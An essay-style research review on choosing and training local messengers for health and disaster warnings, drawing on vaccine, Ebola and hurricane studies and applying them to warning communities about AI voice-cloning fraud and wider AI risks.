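*Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy using Local Ambassadors* (Islam, Kusnadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that sent messengers to the homes of 3,254 adults in 279 villages in West Java, Indonesia, who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine by the spring of 2022. The trial randomly assigned each village one of three kinds of messenger: a health cadre (a volunteer who helps run the village health post), a prominent person whom the participants had nominated as respected, trusted and credible, or a layperson. The messengers made two half-hour visits to each participant, about a week apart, with the same information.

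The cadres and the nominated people did not do better than the laypeople, although Islam and colleagues had expected them to. About 3.6% of participants had received a vaccine by the end. The rate was 3.8% with cadres, 3.7% with laypeople and 3.2% with nominated people. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ clearly either. Participants rated the nominated messengers as better at explaining the vaccine's benefits but learned no more from them.

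The trial could have missed a fairly large difference. The margin of error on each comparison is nearly 3 percentage points either way, which is wide when so few people had the vaccine. The trial also had no group without visits, so it can't show whether any of the messengers had an effect. Fear of side effects became a less common reason for refusing, falling from 25% to 12%, but this happened in all three groups and might have happened without the visits.

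The clearest difference was in whether the messengers visited. Of the participants with a cadre, 91% said they had received a visit, compared with 81% of those with a nominated person and 75% of those with a layperson. Cadres already visit families as part of their volunteer work. A planner who needs several hundred home visits might do well to start with people who already make them, such as volunteers who deliver meals to pensioners.

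The American and Indonesian results conflict less than they seem to. The American study compared an ordinary man with a doctor, whom viewers saw as much better educated. The Indonesian study had no doctors, and all its messengers lived in the villages where they worked. If laypeople are persuasive because they seem close to their audience, all three kinds of Indonesian messenger had that advantage. Black Americans also have particular reasons to distrust doctors, including the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

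Timing probably matters too. The American men gave their intentions when COVID-19 vaccines were just arriving. The Indonesians had stayed unvaccinated for over a year, through campaigns that involved the police and the army, and 60% of them rejected even the idea of being paid to get vaccinated, so many were probably beyond persuasion by any messenger. Some of the gap may also be chance, because the American effect on intentions was clear for only one of the two vaccines, in a sample of just under 600 men.

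The American result is the more useful one for AI. A listener who suspects doctors of serving drug companies may well suspect AI researchers of serving AI companies. A neighbour who passes on the same advice, and says where she got it, avoids some of that suspicion. The result should still be applied with caution, because nobody has run the experiment with AI and many people may have no settled view of AI researchers.

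### Finding the people who spread news

A messenger must reach people as well as persuade them. A planner could find people who reach others by mapping who talks to whom, but this takes many interviews in all but the smallest communities. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) tried asking residents to identify these people instead. The "Gossips" version of the Facebook adverts used the same method.

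Their first trial took place in 213 villages in Karnataka, in southern India. Interviewers asked up to 15 households in each village who would be best at spreading news about something like a fair or a new loan, and who the respected elders were. The researchers then told three to five people in each village about a raffle, which anyone could enter with a free phone call, and asked them to spread the word. In some villages they chose people residents had named as good at spreading news, in others they chose elders, and in the rest they picked households at random.

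Villages with good news-spreaders produced an average of 11.7 calls, compared with 8.1 for those with random households and 6.9 for those with elders. The difference between the first two could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but some random households included a good news-spreader, which makes the comparison less clear. When Banerjee and colleagues compared villages where at least one good news-spreader had heard about the raffle with villages where none had, the gap was 3.8 calls, or 65%, and chance was a less likely explanation (p = 0.04). They left out one village where a news-spreader had put up posters and 106 calls came in.

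The elders' poor results suggest caution about recruiting local leaders first, though the elders may have thought a raffle was beneath them. The second trial therefore used childhood vaccination, in 521 villages in the northern state of Haryana. The researchers randomly divided the villages into four groups. In three groups, interviewers asked 17 households in each village for up to four names, and the six people named most often became "ambassadors" if they agreed. Residents in one group named people who were good at spreading news, those in another named people whose advice others trusted, and those in the third named people who were both. In the fourth group, the researchers invited the heads of six randomly chosen households in each village. For about a year, the ambassadors received a monthly text and phone call about the next vaccination session, and passed the news on to whomever they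 liked.

In villages with random ambassadors, 18.1 children came to a typical monthly session and had at least one vaccine, compared with 23 in villages with news-spreaders. Villages with trusted ambassadors fell in between, and their results were not clearly different from either group's, so the trial doesn't show that trust is unimportant. It suggests that asking "Who is good at spreading news?" works at least as well as asking "Whom do you trust?", even for a decision about a child's health.

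*Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at the Haryana programme. The programme also gave some parents phone credit for vaccinating their children and texted reminders to some of them. Across all these conditions, villages with news-spreaders gave about 26% more measles vaccines. But when the researchers examined all 75 combinations, news-spreaders on their own did not stand out. The best package combined them with reminders and with phone credit that grew with each vaccine. It raised measles vaccinations by 44%, after correcting for the tendency to overestimate the effect of the top-performing package. News-spreaders with reminders but no phone credit were the only package that increased vaccinations per dollar. Trusted ambassadors also did well when they could tell parents about generous phone credit and parents received reminders.

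The likely reason is that people pass on news more easily than advice. "There's phone credit at the clinic on Tuesday" is news, while everyone has already heard that vaccination is important. The AI warnings most like the Haryana message are equally concrete. A news-spreader could tell people that someone rang three families on the estate last week using a copied voice, and that the bank's fraud line is now open on Sundays. She would probably have more trouble spreading the idea that AI systems are hard to test.

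### How villagers know who spreads news

It may seem strange that this method works, because studies find that people know little about who is friends with whom beyond their own circle. Banerjee and colleagues explain it with a measure they call diffusion centrality, the number of times that people can expect to hear a piece of news if it starts with a particular person. Suppose that in each round, anyone who has heard the news tells each of their contacts with probability *q*, and that people lose interest after *T* rounds. If *g* is a table showing who talks to whom, then

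diffusion centrality = (*q*g + (*q*g)² + … + (*q*g)ᵀ) · 1

where the final 1 stands for a column of ones, which adds up the hearings across everybody in the community.

Suppose news spreads for two rounds (*T* = 2), and each person who hears it has an even chance of telling each friend in the next round (*q* = ½). Anita has four friends, who talk only to her. She can expect to tell two of them in the first round. Each of those two then has an even chance of repeating the news to her, which adds one hearing, for a total of three. Bina has only two friends, but each of them has five other friends. She can expect to tell one of them in the first round, and that friend then has an even chance of telling each of six people, including Bina. This adds three hearings, for a total of four, so Bina spreads the news further than Anita even though she has half as many friends.

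Villagers can learn who spreads news most widely without mapping the network, which none of them could do. If a villager keeps a rough count of how often she hears news that started with each person, her ranking will in time match the ranking by diffusion centrality, a measure of how widely news from each person spreads. In 33 villages where the researchers had already mapped the network, residents did tend to name people with high diffusion centrality, even after allowing for who was a leader and who lived in the middle of the village. They may also have picked people for charm or talkativeness, which a map of friendships doesn't show.

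The method has limits. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014) pointed out in an earlier version of the paper that the raffle was designed so that nobody needed to trust the person who told them about it, and that the communities had only about a thousand people each. Residents of a large city would struggle to name its best news-spreaders. In a place with deep social divisions, people may know only who is well connected on their own side, so a planner would have to ask each group separately. The villagers in Haryana also named mostly men, and only about one in eight of the news-spreaders was a woman, although the subject was children's vaccines. A planner who wants to warn grandmothers about cloned voices should check that grandmothers talk to the people chosen to spread the warning.

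People who are good at spreading news are presumably good at spreading rumours too. This is a reason to recruit them early, so that they have someone to call when they receive a suspicious recording.

### The HIV opinion leaders

The largest test of popular people as messengers found no benefit. *Results of the NIMH collaborative HIV/sexually transmitted disease prevention trial* (NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group, 2010) reports a trial, run in five countries from 2002 to 2007, of a programme that trained well-liked people to recommend safer sex in conversations with their friends and acquaintances. The researchers chose 20 to 40 venues in each country, paired similar ones, and randomly assigned one of each pair to the programme to see whether people there would take fewer sexual risks and catch fewer infections.

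However, people at the other venues received intensive counselling, testing and treatment, according to the aidsmap news report *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*. The trial therefore shows that opinion leaders added no detectable benefit to this care, but not how they would have compared with no programme at all.

The investigators argued that a poor community would find it easier to sustain the opinion leaders than the intensive care. That is plausible, but being affordable only helps if the programme works. A more useful lesson for planners is to compare a new programme with the protections people already have. If a bank already phones customers before releasing any large transfer, a network of church volunteers may prevent very little further fraud. Where no bank does this, the volunteers could prevent much more, or the planner could spend her time persuading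 the banks to make these calls.

### Whom people say they trust

Most programmes choose messengers by asking people whom they trust. *COVID-19 Vaccination Messengers, Communication Channels, and Messages Trusted Among Black Communities* (Rabin and Kohler, 2023) reviewed 22 American studies, 18 of which covered messengers. Participants trusted personal doctors in 12 studies, friends, family and neighbours in nine, and church and faith leaders in seven. Four studies covered celebrities and politicians, with mixed results. Some participants wanted to see famous people have the vaccine, and others were unmoved.

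These counts show how often a messenger came up, but they are weak evidence of how much difference one makes. They also leave out any messenger whom researchers never asked about. Seventeen of the 22 studies relied on surveys, interviews or focus groups without an experiment. One of the few experiments, with 2,117 unvaccinated adults, found that an expert of the participant's own race had no effect on intentions, although participants in several other studies had said that Black doctors and scientists would be more trustworthy.

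Trials show that people can rate a messenger highly without following the advice. The Black men in Alsan and Eichmeyer's study rated doctors higher than laypeople but responded better to laypeople. In West Java, the nominated messengers earned the best ratings but produced no extra vaccinations. People may rate a speaker on her general qualifications but decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice on other grounds, such as whether someone like them would follow it.

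Still, what people say in surveys matters. In surveys, people are usually asked about their own doctor, who may have treated them for years, while the American experiment used a stranger in a white coat. Rabin and Kohler describe a trial with 8,287 older Black and Latino patients in California, in which messages from patients' own primary care doctors raised vaccination rates compared with no such messages. The trial can't show whether the effect came from the doctor or simply from being reminded, but a familiar doctor may persuade people even if an unfamiliar one does not. Collins and colleagues also found that people may believe a claim less after hearing it from a source they distrust.

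Surveys are best at ruling people out. If half the parents at a school say they would never believe the head teacher, training him would do little good. To choose among the remaining candidates, a planner could have two or three of them give the same short talk to different, randomly chosen groups, then check a month later which group has done more of what the talk advised. Asking the groups to rate the speakers would be cheaper, but it would measure their opinions of the speakers rather than whether they acted on the advice.

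### Teaching messengers to listen

Once the planner has chosen her messengers, she has to train them. Several programmes now teach messengers how to hold a conversation instead of teaching them facts. Facts often fail to address what is bothering the other person, as may have happened with the experts' replies in the British vaccine trial.

One such method, known as AIMS, has four steps: Announce, Inquire, Mirror and Secure. The messenger first announces what she has come about and what she recommends. She then inquires what the other person thinks and hears him out without correcting him. Next she mirrors his concern by putting it into her own words and checking that she has understood. Only then does she give information, if he wants it, and try to secure his trust. If he doesn't agree to do anything, she leaves on good terms so that they can talk again.

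Suppose a church volunteer visits a retired widower and tells him that families in the congregation are agreeing on code words because scammers can now copy voices. He replies that he would know his own daughter anywhere. The volunteer may want to explain how good the copies are, but if she asks him about his answer instead, she may find that he already believes the copies are convincing and thinks that demanding a password would insult his daughter. She repeats this back to him, and he agrees that it's the problem. Explaining voice cloning would not have helped. She might suggest that he ask his daughter to choose the word, so that it becomes her idea.

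Motivational interviewing is an older method similar to this one. The psychologist William Miller developed it for people with drinking problems and later refined it with Stephen Rollnick. The interviewer asks open questions, notices what the person has already done well, reflects back what he says and occasionally sums it up. She asks permission before offering information, then asks what he makes of it. She tries to get him to voice his own reasons for changing, on the theory that people find their own arguments more convincing than anyone else's. The method takes practice, and volunteers with one afternoon of training will probably manage the open questions but forget the other techniques.

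Training messengers to listen well doesn't guarantee results. Islam and colleagues hired a professor of communication to help train their messengers to listen, adapt to each participant's reasons and end the first visit by asking for a commitment, but very few participants got the vaccine.

The Health Ambassadors trial tested AIMS on a larger scale. *Mobilizing voices for science to promote trust in vaccination* (2024), its entry in the public ISRCTN trial registry, describes a cluster-randomised trial in 12 cities in Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi, Senegal and Zimbabwe. The researchers chose 128 health centres and looked for nearby households where at least one adult had never had a COVID-19 vaccine. For half the centres, an ambassador had six weeks to hold at least two private conversations, of about 30 minutes each, with members of each of 24 nearby households. The other households received no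 visits. The trial mainly tested whether the visits raised trust in vaccines, and secondarily whether more people got vaccinated.

This trial used experts as messengers, the opposite of what Alsan and Eichmeyer's results would suggest. Its designers argued that people want to hear from someone with expertise, so they chose nurses and health workers in Malawi and Zimbabwe and recent biomedical graduates in Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. The trial enrolled 3,773 participants and has finished, but the registry entry gives no results. Even a clear success would leave the cause uncertain, because the visited households got an expert, a listener and an hour of attention together.

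AIMS and motivational interviewing both assume that the messenger knows where the conversation should end up. That is reasonable for fraud, since the widower also wants to keep his savings, but much less so for the larger risks of AI. A volunteer who has learned to draw out a person's reasons for worrying about AI, and to pass quickly over his reasons for not worrying, is steering him towards a conclusion that many well-informed people reject. If he notices, he will also have good grounds to discount what she tells him, since she would presumably have left out anything inconvenient. She can instead announce the topic without recommending a conclusion, ask what he has heard, and offer to explain what researchers agree and disagree about. She should also tell him at the start that she has come to inform him, and then do only that.

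### The first training session

The Indonesian and African programmes gave their messengers similar conversation guides, short sets of facts and practical instructions. Islam and colleagues also tested their messages on a group of villagers beforehand, and gave each messenger a log book and a guide with answers to common questions. They wanted every messenger to have had at least one dose of the vaccine, which they took as a sign of strong trust in it.

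A first session on voice cloning could take two hours for about a dozen people. The trainer might begin by asking whether anyone has had a suspicious call. Somebody usually has, and that story will be more useful to the group than a slide about the technology. The trainer could then play a cloned voice, ideally that of a colleague who has agreed to it, next to the real one. This is meant to teach the messengers not to expect to hear the difference, because listeners who think they can spot a fake may be easier to fool.

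The group should then learn one action well. Hanging up and calling back on a number you already have is a good candidate, because it works whether or not the caller is genuine. Everyone should try it on their own phone, since some will discover that they have no number for their grandson except the one in the call log. By the end of the session, each messenger should have set up for her own family whatever she will recommend to others.

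Messengers should spend most of the remaining time practising in pairs, with one person playing a neighbour who is bored, embarrassed or annoyed. Embarrassment deserves particular attention because a woman who lost money last year may decide from a careless remark that the whole church thinks her a fool, and the messenger will never hear about it. The trainer can finish by handing out one page with the advice, the bank's number and the name of someone to call with questions. A session on wider AI risks needs a different plan because there is no single action to rehearse. Messengers will need more time to try out explanations on one another and find out which parts they don't understand.

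### When the messenger does not know or does not agree

Someone will eventually ask a question that the training did not cover, and the messenger should say that she doesn't know. Many volunteers find this hard because they think it will damage their credibility, but the model of belief change suggests that admitting ignorance protects it.

A messenger's confirmation is stronger evidence when she admits what she doesn't know instead of guessing. For example, a messenger might think she knows the answers to half the questions people ask her, and be right 95% of the time on those. If she guesses at random on the rest, she will confirm 72.5% of true claims and 27.5% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. If she admits ignorance on the rest, she will confirm 47.5% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones, and the ratio is 19. A listener who starts at 20% belief in a claim would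 move to about 40% if she guesses when unsure, and to about 83% if she admits ignorance. He will respond this way only if he has noticed which kind of messenger she is, and the surest way for him to notice is to hear her say "I don't know" now and then.

A messenger who can't answer a question has to find out. The programme should give her a named person to ring who has promised an answer by a certain time, perhaps the same day for a suspected fraud and a week for a question about AI research. If she writes down each question she couldn't answer, the trainers will also learn what to add to the next session. Someone who may be in the middle of a fraud can't wait even an hour, so every messenger needs one piece of advice that is safe to give without any further facts, which is not to send money until you have spoken some other way to the person who seems to be asking for it.

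Messengers who disagree with the programme are harder to handle. A pastor may be glad to warn people about cloned voices but think that talk of AI escaping human control is nonsense, or he may think it is the most important subject in the world and that the official leaflet understates it. Making him recite the leaflet would be dishonest, and his congregation would probably notice. On contested questions, he can report the programme's position and explain why he disagrees, or leave the subject to someone else. The programme should find out about such disagreements before it sends him out, and let him decline a topic without losing his role.

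With practical facts, however, a messenger who is convinced that the bank's advice is wrong should tell the organisers, who may find that he's right. In the meantime, he should not give his congregation a different phone number. If he can't pass on the advice in good conscience, he should step aside from that part of the work.

### Materials written with AI

Small programmes often have good reason to use AI to write their leaflets. A chatbot can condense a bank's three pages of guidance into half a page of plain Portuguese in seconds. But a programme that warns people about AI deception has more to lose than most from hiding its own use of AI. If a parishioner finds out that a chatbot wrote the pastor's heartfelt letter about fake voices, he may doubt the rest of the programme.

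One argument against disclosure is that some readers will distrust an accurate leaflet as soon as they see that AI helped to write it, and may then ignore advice that would have saved them money. Readers would also learn nothing from a label on every document that had been through a spellchecker. None of the trials described so far tested how disclosure affects a messenger's credibility, so a planner has to weigh an immediate loss of trust, of unknown size, against the risk that readers will discover the AI's role later.

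Under the model, a reader should consider how likely the leaflet would be to contain a claim if the claim were false. An unchecked leaflet from a chatbot could easily contain an invented phone number. If the branch manager has checked every line and signed it, the leaflet is about as reliable as the manager. So the most useful disclosure gives both the AI's role and the name of the person who checked the text, for example: "We drafted this leaflet with AI. Maria Santos at the High Street branch checked it on 3 March." The disclosure should appear when AI has written much of the text or made a picture or a voice. It should also be true, so Maria Santos needs time to do the checking.

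Personal messages need a stricter rule. People listen to a messenger because they think she is speaking for herself, so she should write her own letters and record her own voice. The programme should use a copied voice only in a demonstration, and should tell the audience that the voice is copied before playing it. Alsan and Eichmeyer could put actors in white coats because they were running an experiment, and they told the participants at the end of the follow-up survey. A community programme that did the same would be deceiving people in the way it warns them about.

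## Preparing for urgent warnings: Ebola and natural disasters

In an emergency, there is little time to recruit messengers, train them and wait for their neighbours to trust them. Liberia had to do all of this during the Ebola epidemic, after its first attempt had failed. Its campaign shows how local people can persuade others to listen to a government that few believe. Research on hurricanes and heatwaves describes what people do in the minutes or hours between hearing a warning and acting on it.

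### Liberia's Ebola campaign

Liberians had lived through civil war and years of official corruption, and many thought their government capable of killing for money. Tsai, Morse and Blair surveyed residents of Monrovia, the capital, for *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (2020), and 38% said that at the start of the epidemic they had believed Ebola was "a lie just so the government could get money" from foreign donors.

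The government began an awareness campaign in June 2014, using the mass media and sending health ministry staff from door to door. Residents met the staff with disbelief and violence. One rumour was that the government was sending strangers to poison the wells, and another was that they were spraying poison through people's windows. A social worker for the city recalled that her team went out three times without success. Officials then stopped visiting people themselves and looked for residents to do it.

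They found volunteers through fliers in markets, radio adverts and word of mouth. Many were already organising their neighbours against the disease. The volunteers attended a workshop of one or two days, received T-shirts, vests, bibs or badges, and took responsibility for particular blocks in their own communities. They explained the symptoms, told people where to get care and urged them to follow the emergency rules. Most also reported regularly to supervisors on whether residents were listening and obeying the rules, and whether anyone new seemed to have Ebola. One volunteer wrote down people's reasons for believing the rumours, then asked the head of the crisis response for facts to answer them.

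Residents were so wary that they wanted to see identification even from people they recognised, but the ministry's name on official badges frightened them. Canvassers from More Than Me, a local non-profit, had been going door to door in the slum of West Point for weeks, but when they first wore ministry vests, people tried to throw water on them. They started wearing the non-profit's T-shirt three days a week and the vest on the other four, so residents could see they were the same people doing the same work.

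### What the visits achieved

Tsai and colleagues ran their survey in 78 randomly chosen communities in December 2014. Of the 1,188 people asked about visits, 40% said government health workers had come to talk about Ebola in the previous five months. The researchers compared these people with others in the same community who reported no visit, and adjusted for differences such as age, education, income and past votes.

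People who reported a visit were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the health ministry than those who did not; 27% of the whole sample trusted it. Their support for the control policies was 15 points higher, on an index that averaged 56 out of 100. They were 10 points less likely to have broken the ban on public gatherings in the past two weeks, which 23% of the sample admitted doing. The largest difference was in support for burials by government workers, which was 26 points higher among people who reported a visit, even though these burials went against custom. The two groups were about equally likely to break the curfew and to think the ministry capable of providing good care.

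Nobody assigned the visits at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Organisers told the volunteers to knock on every door, but there were too many to reach. If the volunteers tended to skip houses where someone had thrown a stone at them, the people they visited would already have been more trusting. People who liked the government may also have remembered its visits better. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and some may have made it sound better than it was. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since people who had a visit presumably talked to neighbours who had not, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

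Two checks make it more likely that the effect is real. People who reported visits had voted much like those who did not in the previous election. Visits from charities and other non-governmental organisations were associated with only a 4-point rise in support for the control policies and no rise in trust in the ministry. If people had simply said yes to everything, the gaps would have been similar for both kinds of visit.

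In March 2015 the researchers questioned 610 of the same people again. Those who had been more trusting in December were no more likely to have had a visit since. Trust in the ministry rose by 10 points more among people who reported a visit that winter than among the rest. Comparing changes removes the influence of any fixed difference between the groups. However, the people with winter visits had started about 6 points lower, which could be due to chance, so some of their rise may have been a return to normal. The visits probably increased trust, but by how much is uncertain.

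The survey can't show that volunteers did better than officials would have done in the same months. The officials went first, when many residents had yet to see the disease. By the time the volunteers were at work, people had watched health workers and foreign doctors die of it, and the volunteers cited those deaths as evidence that Ebola was real. Some of their success may therefore have been due to timing.

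### Why people believed the volunteers

To find out why the visits worked, Tsai and colleagues interviewed about 80 people in 40 of the communities in the spring of 2015. They concluded that neighbours believed the volunteers because they could watch and punish them.

Residents suspected that anyone in a ministry T-shirt was taking a share of the foreign money, so it mattered that they could watch how volunteers lived. A volunteer whose life had not improved could point to that as evidence that he had not taken any. When people accused one man of helping the government find victims, he asked, "would I still be wearing slippers?" Another said his neighbours trusted him only after they saw that he owned a single bucket.

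The volunteers also deliberately made themselves easy to punish. Some showed residents where they lived. One wrote his phone number on walls around the community. Others stressed that they belonged to a particular church or school where angry neighbours could find them. MIT News' *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic* quotes Tsai comparing them to "guarantors for a loan". In the model of belief change, a messenger who will suffer for telling a falsehood is less likely to tell one, so what she says has a higher likelihood ratio.

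The volunteers probably didn't succeed just because everyone already liked them. Monrovia's communities have 3,000 to 5,000 residents, many of whom moved there during or after the war, and only 30% of the people who reported a visit had known any of the canvassers beforehand. Volunteers also described being insulted and having stones thrown at them in the early days, which would be surprising if they were already popular. Still, 30% is a sizeable minority, and the effect may have been strongest among them. Comparing people who knew their canvasser with people who didn't would test this better than the interviews do.

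Community chairmen chose interviewees who had worked on the response, so most of the testimony about why residents changed their minds comes from the volunteers who persuaded them. A canvasser may well prefer to think that people believed her because she had risked her own safety, even if her fifth visit or a funeral next door convinced them. The theory is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying how easily residents could trace and punish a messenger.

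Responders in the Democratic Republic of Congo have had a much harder time in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. *Violence Against Ebola Responders Mounts In DRC As Red Cross Condemns Attacks* (Anderson, 2026) reports that twelve Red Cross volunteers were injured in 100 days. By August, attackers had killed eight health workers, according to the United Nations coordinator quoted in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). In *Angry Mobs Are Attacking Health Workers in Congo* (Schneid, 2026), health workers blame the attacks mainly on fear and mistrust. Sriram Shamasunder argues in an essay carried by allAfrica (2026) that more education will not help much, because people's resistance comes from their history with outsiders and not from misunderstanding the disease. Accountability protects a messenger only if people find out whether she lied before they punish her.

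Pay creates another difficulty. In November, *Why Is the DRC Ebola Outbreak Continuing?* (Doran, 2026) listed unpaid wages among the problems still disrupting the Congolese response. Some Liberian volunteers were bitter about working for nothing, but people believed the volunteers partly because they were unpaid. A programme that pays its messengers should probably publish the amount so that neighbours can see it is modest.

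Messengers in a network for AI warnings can be easy to find and hold accountable without painting their phone numbers on walls, where harassers could see the numbers too. A messenger can be at the parish office every Thursday morning, and the programme can publish a record of each warning she has passed on and whether it was right. The programme has to build this record before an emergency, because the Liberian volunteers needed weeks of visits to win people over.

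### From hearing a warning to acting on it

The Ebola volunteers had months, but people may have only ten minutes to respond to a tornado warning, and they spend some of that time deciding whether to believe it. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on decades of disaster research to set out the steps in that decision.

The process starts with a warning, something people see or hear for themselves, such as a funnel cloud, or the sight of other people reacting. It continues only if people receive the information, pay attention to it and understand it. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings that residents who listened to Spanish stations never heard.

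People then work through five questions, drawing on what they already think about the threat, the possible ways to protect themselves, and the officials, journalists and neighbours involved.

| Stage in the model | What people ask | What a messenger can tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | Who issued the warning and how to check it |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Which streets are in danger, and what could happen there |
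| Protective action search | What could I do? | The actions that would work |
| Protective action assessment | Which of them is best? | Why to leave by the north road, or why to stay indoors |
| Protective action implementation | Do I have to do it now? | The latest safe time to start |

Someone who can't answer one of these questions goes looking for information. She works out what she needs to know, where she could get it and whether she needs it at once, then returns to the question with what she has found. A vague warning can keep people repeating this search until it is too late to act. For example, officials often advise residents to boil their drinking water without saying whether they should also boil water for making ice, brushing their teeth or washing dishes. A person who has answered every question may still be unable to act because she has no car or her son is at school across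 town.

Few people go through all the stages in order, and a credible enough source can get people to leave without explaining why. Researchers tested some of the causal chains the model predicts, such as experience of a hazard raising fear of it and fear leading to preparation, and found only partial support for them. The model is most useful for finding what a draft warning leaves out.

### Why people check first

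Disaster researchers call the search for confirmation "milling". The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes it as people consulting one another and forming ideas about how much danger they are in. *Wireless Emergency Alert messages* describes a simulated campus shooting and explosion in which only about one in five people who received a phone alert took protective action immediately.

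It is reasonable for people to check a warning with a second source before acting. Disasters are rare, so people need strong evidence to believe a warning, and leaving home takes money and effort. A second source adds real evidence if it learned of the danger independently. Panic is rare, though officials often fear it. Lindell and Perry attribute bad decisions in disasters more often to poor information than to poor reasoning.

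But checking a warning takes time and may fail. In many disasters, so many people call at once that calls don't go through, and emergency services are too busy to answer. People then turn to the news and to their friends. A trusted messenger should expect questions as soon as the alert goes out, and she needs the answers by then.

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, found that people who read longer warnings were less inclined to look for confirmation than people who read short ones. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, in *Content Mapping*, list five things that a warning should contain: who is sending it, what the hazard is and what it could do, where the hazard is, what to do, and when. A large majority of American phone alerts leave out at least one of these.

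### Officials, news media and neighbours

Studies suggest that official warnings strongly affect whether people evacuate before a hurricane. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of real evacuations with 11 of what people said they would do in an imaginary storm. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a risky area or a mobile home, expected severe harm, or saw other people react. Demographic traits had weaker effects. In at least one recent American hurricane, however, evacuation decisions differed by party loyalty.

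In the dissertation that preceded the review, Huang (2014) found that seeing peers evacuate had a strong and consistent effect on whether people left, while relying on peers or the news media for information about the storm had weaker effects. So a messenger whose neighbours see her leaving may persuade more people than one who telephones them all and stays home. But most of this evidence comes from asking people afterwards, and those who left may be more likely to remember an order to leave. Neighbours also face the same wind and water, which would make them leave together even if nobody copied anyone.

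Intermediaries are still useful despite these findings. American officials start with far more credibility than Liberia's did, and a local messenger can translate an official warning, confirm that it is genuine and drive people to a shelter. Issuing a competing warning would do harm, because people who receive conflicting messages go back to searching for information.

### Building trust in heat warnings

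Warning people about heat is harder than warning them about a hurricane in one respect, because many people enjoy hot weather and do not see it as a threat. Mattson and Adame, in *Trust‐Building Communication for Extreme Heat Preparedness*, showed 90-second videos to 551 Americans and varied both the agency behind the video and whether the script tried to build trust. Participants rated local emergency agencies as more trustworthy than state or national ones, and the trust-building scripts improved attitudes towards heat risk. The experiment measured participants' ratings and intentions but not their actions.

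There is little evidence on whether warnings change behaviour. *Effective public health messaging for adverse weather events* (Iacopini, Junge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies for Scottish health planners and found only three that could show whether a warning had changed what people did, all of them about heat. None of the 32 compared the effects of different messengers. In the most instructive of the three, researchers in Japan gave some people bottled water along with the heat warning. These people drank more often and did more to cool themselves than people who received only the warning, although they had learned no more about heat illness. The bottle may have served as a reminder as well as a drink, and a messenger who delivers a fan with a warning is using the same method.

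*Health-informed early warning interventions for heat stress adaptation in a warming climate* (2026) describes a newer trial that compared channels. Researchers sent identical warnings to communities in Ningbo, China, through the messaging app WeChat, text messages, AI voice calls and digital displays. Emergency visits for heat illness were 26% lower in the periods with warnings, and WeChat and the AI calls did best. The trial included only five communities, so the comparison between channels is shaky. AI voice calls would also be an odd choice for a network that tells people to be suspicious of unexpected calls.

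### A standing procedure

Lindell and Perry advise communities to do most of the work between emergencies, because improvised warnings can fail badly. The first step is to make a list of contacts. Suppose a coordinator phones five lead messengers, each of them phones five others, and each of those phones five more. The warning reaches 155 people in three rounds. But if one lead messenger's phone is off, 31 people, including her, miss the warning. If everyone has a 90% chance of answering, independently of the rest, a person in the last round has only a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of getting the message. Giving each of the two messengers above that person in the chain an equally reachable deputy raises this to 88%. The network should test the list twice a year and open every test message with the word "drill".

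It should also settle in advance who can issue a warning. For a flood, this might be the county emergency office, with a named officer, a deputy and a phone number that messengers already have on paper. When a warning arrives, messengers ring that number to check it, even if the warning gives a different one. If the officer uses a form with spaces for Sutton and colleagues' five items, he will see what he has forgotten. If he doesn't yet know what has happened, he can say so and give the time of the next update.

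Relying on one verified source avoids contradictions, but any mistake in it reaches everyone. Residents who hear the same thing from five neighbours may also assume that five people have checked it. A second person in the office should therefore approve each warning before it goes out, and messengers should say where they got it.

Reports also have to travel back, as they did in Monrovia. A messenger can briefly report what people are hearing, what they are doing, and what is stopping them. If four messengers report that residents think the shelter turns away dogs, the office can correct this within minutes. Somebody must have the job of reading and answering the reports, or the messengers will soon stop sending them.

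Sooner or later the network will pass on something false. If it numbers its warnings and each messenger notes whom she told, a retraction can reach the same people: "Warning 7 was wrong. The bridge is open." Each messenger confirms that she has passed the retraction on, and the coordinator phones anyone who doesn't. The network should also explain the error. According to a summary of hurricane research by PreventionWeb, the United Nations' site on disaster risk, memories of false alarms discourage people from evacuating, but not if they are assured that the storm was unpredictable and that agencies neither blundered nor withheld information. If the network did blunder, it can't honestly offer that assurance, so it should admit the mistake and say what it has changed.

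### How an AI incident would differ from a storm

A resident who doubts a hurricane warning can look at the sky. Many AI incidents would be more like the radiation leaks and toxic gases that Lindell and Perry describe as giving no visible sign. If a video spread in which the mayor said that someone had poisoned the town's water, residents could not check the claim by looking at the water.

An attacker, unlike a storm, can also interfere with the ways people check a warning. Someone with a voice-cloning program could answer the phone in the emergency officer's voice. People who search for confirmation may find a fake news page and a dozen false eyewitnesses that all seem to be separate sources. The network therefore needs a list of agreed phone numbers on paper and, for the most serious messages, people who can meet in person. An attacker may also send a false retraction, so messengers should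 check a message such as "ignore Warning 7" as carefully as they checked the original warning.

Milling, or checking with other people before acting, uses up time that people need to reach safety when a flood is coming. But it protects someone whose caller is demanding money, because the fraud depends on her acting before she has spoken to anyone. The poisoned-water video falls between these cases. People can safely stop drinking from the tap for an hour while the water company tests it, but they could hurt one another in a rush to leave town. A network should look for instructions like not drinking the tap water, which do little harm if the alarm is false and help if it is real.

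Finally, AI has no obvious official source of warnings, as weather does. If an AI system disrupted a hospital's records or a city's payments, the company that built it might know the most but also have the most to lose by disclosing it, while the police, the hospital and the national government might each know only part of what happened. Planners can't know in advance who will understand a new kind of incident, but they can choose who will decide what the network passes on, and ask the hospital, the bank and the water company now whom to call.

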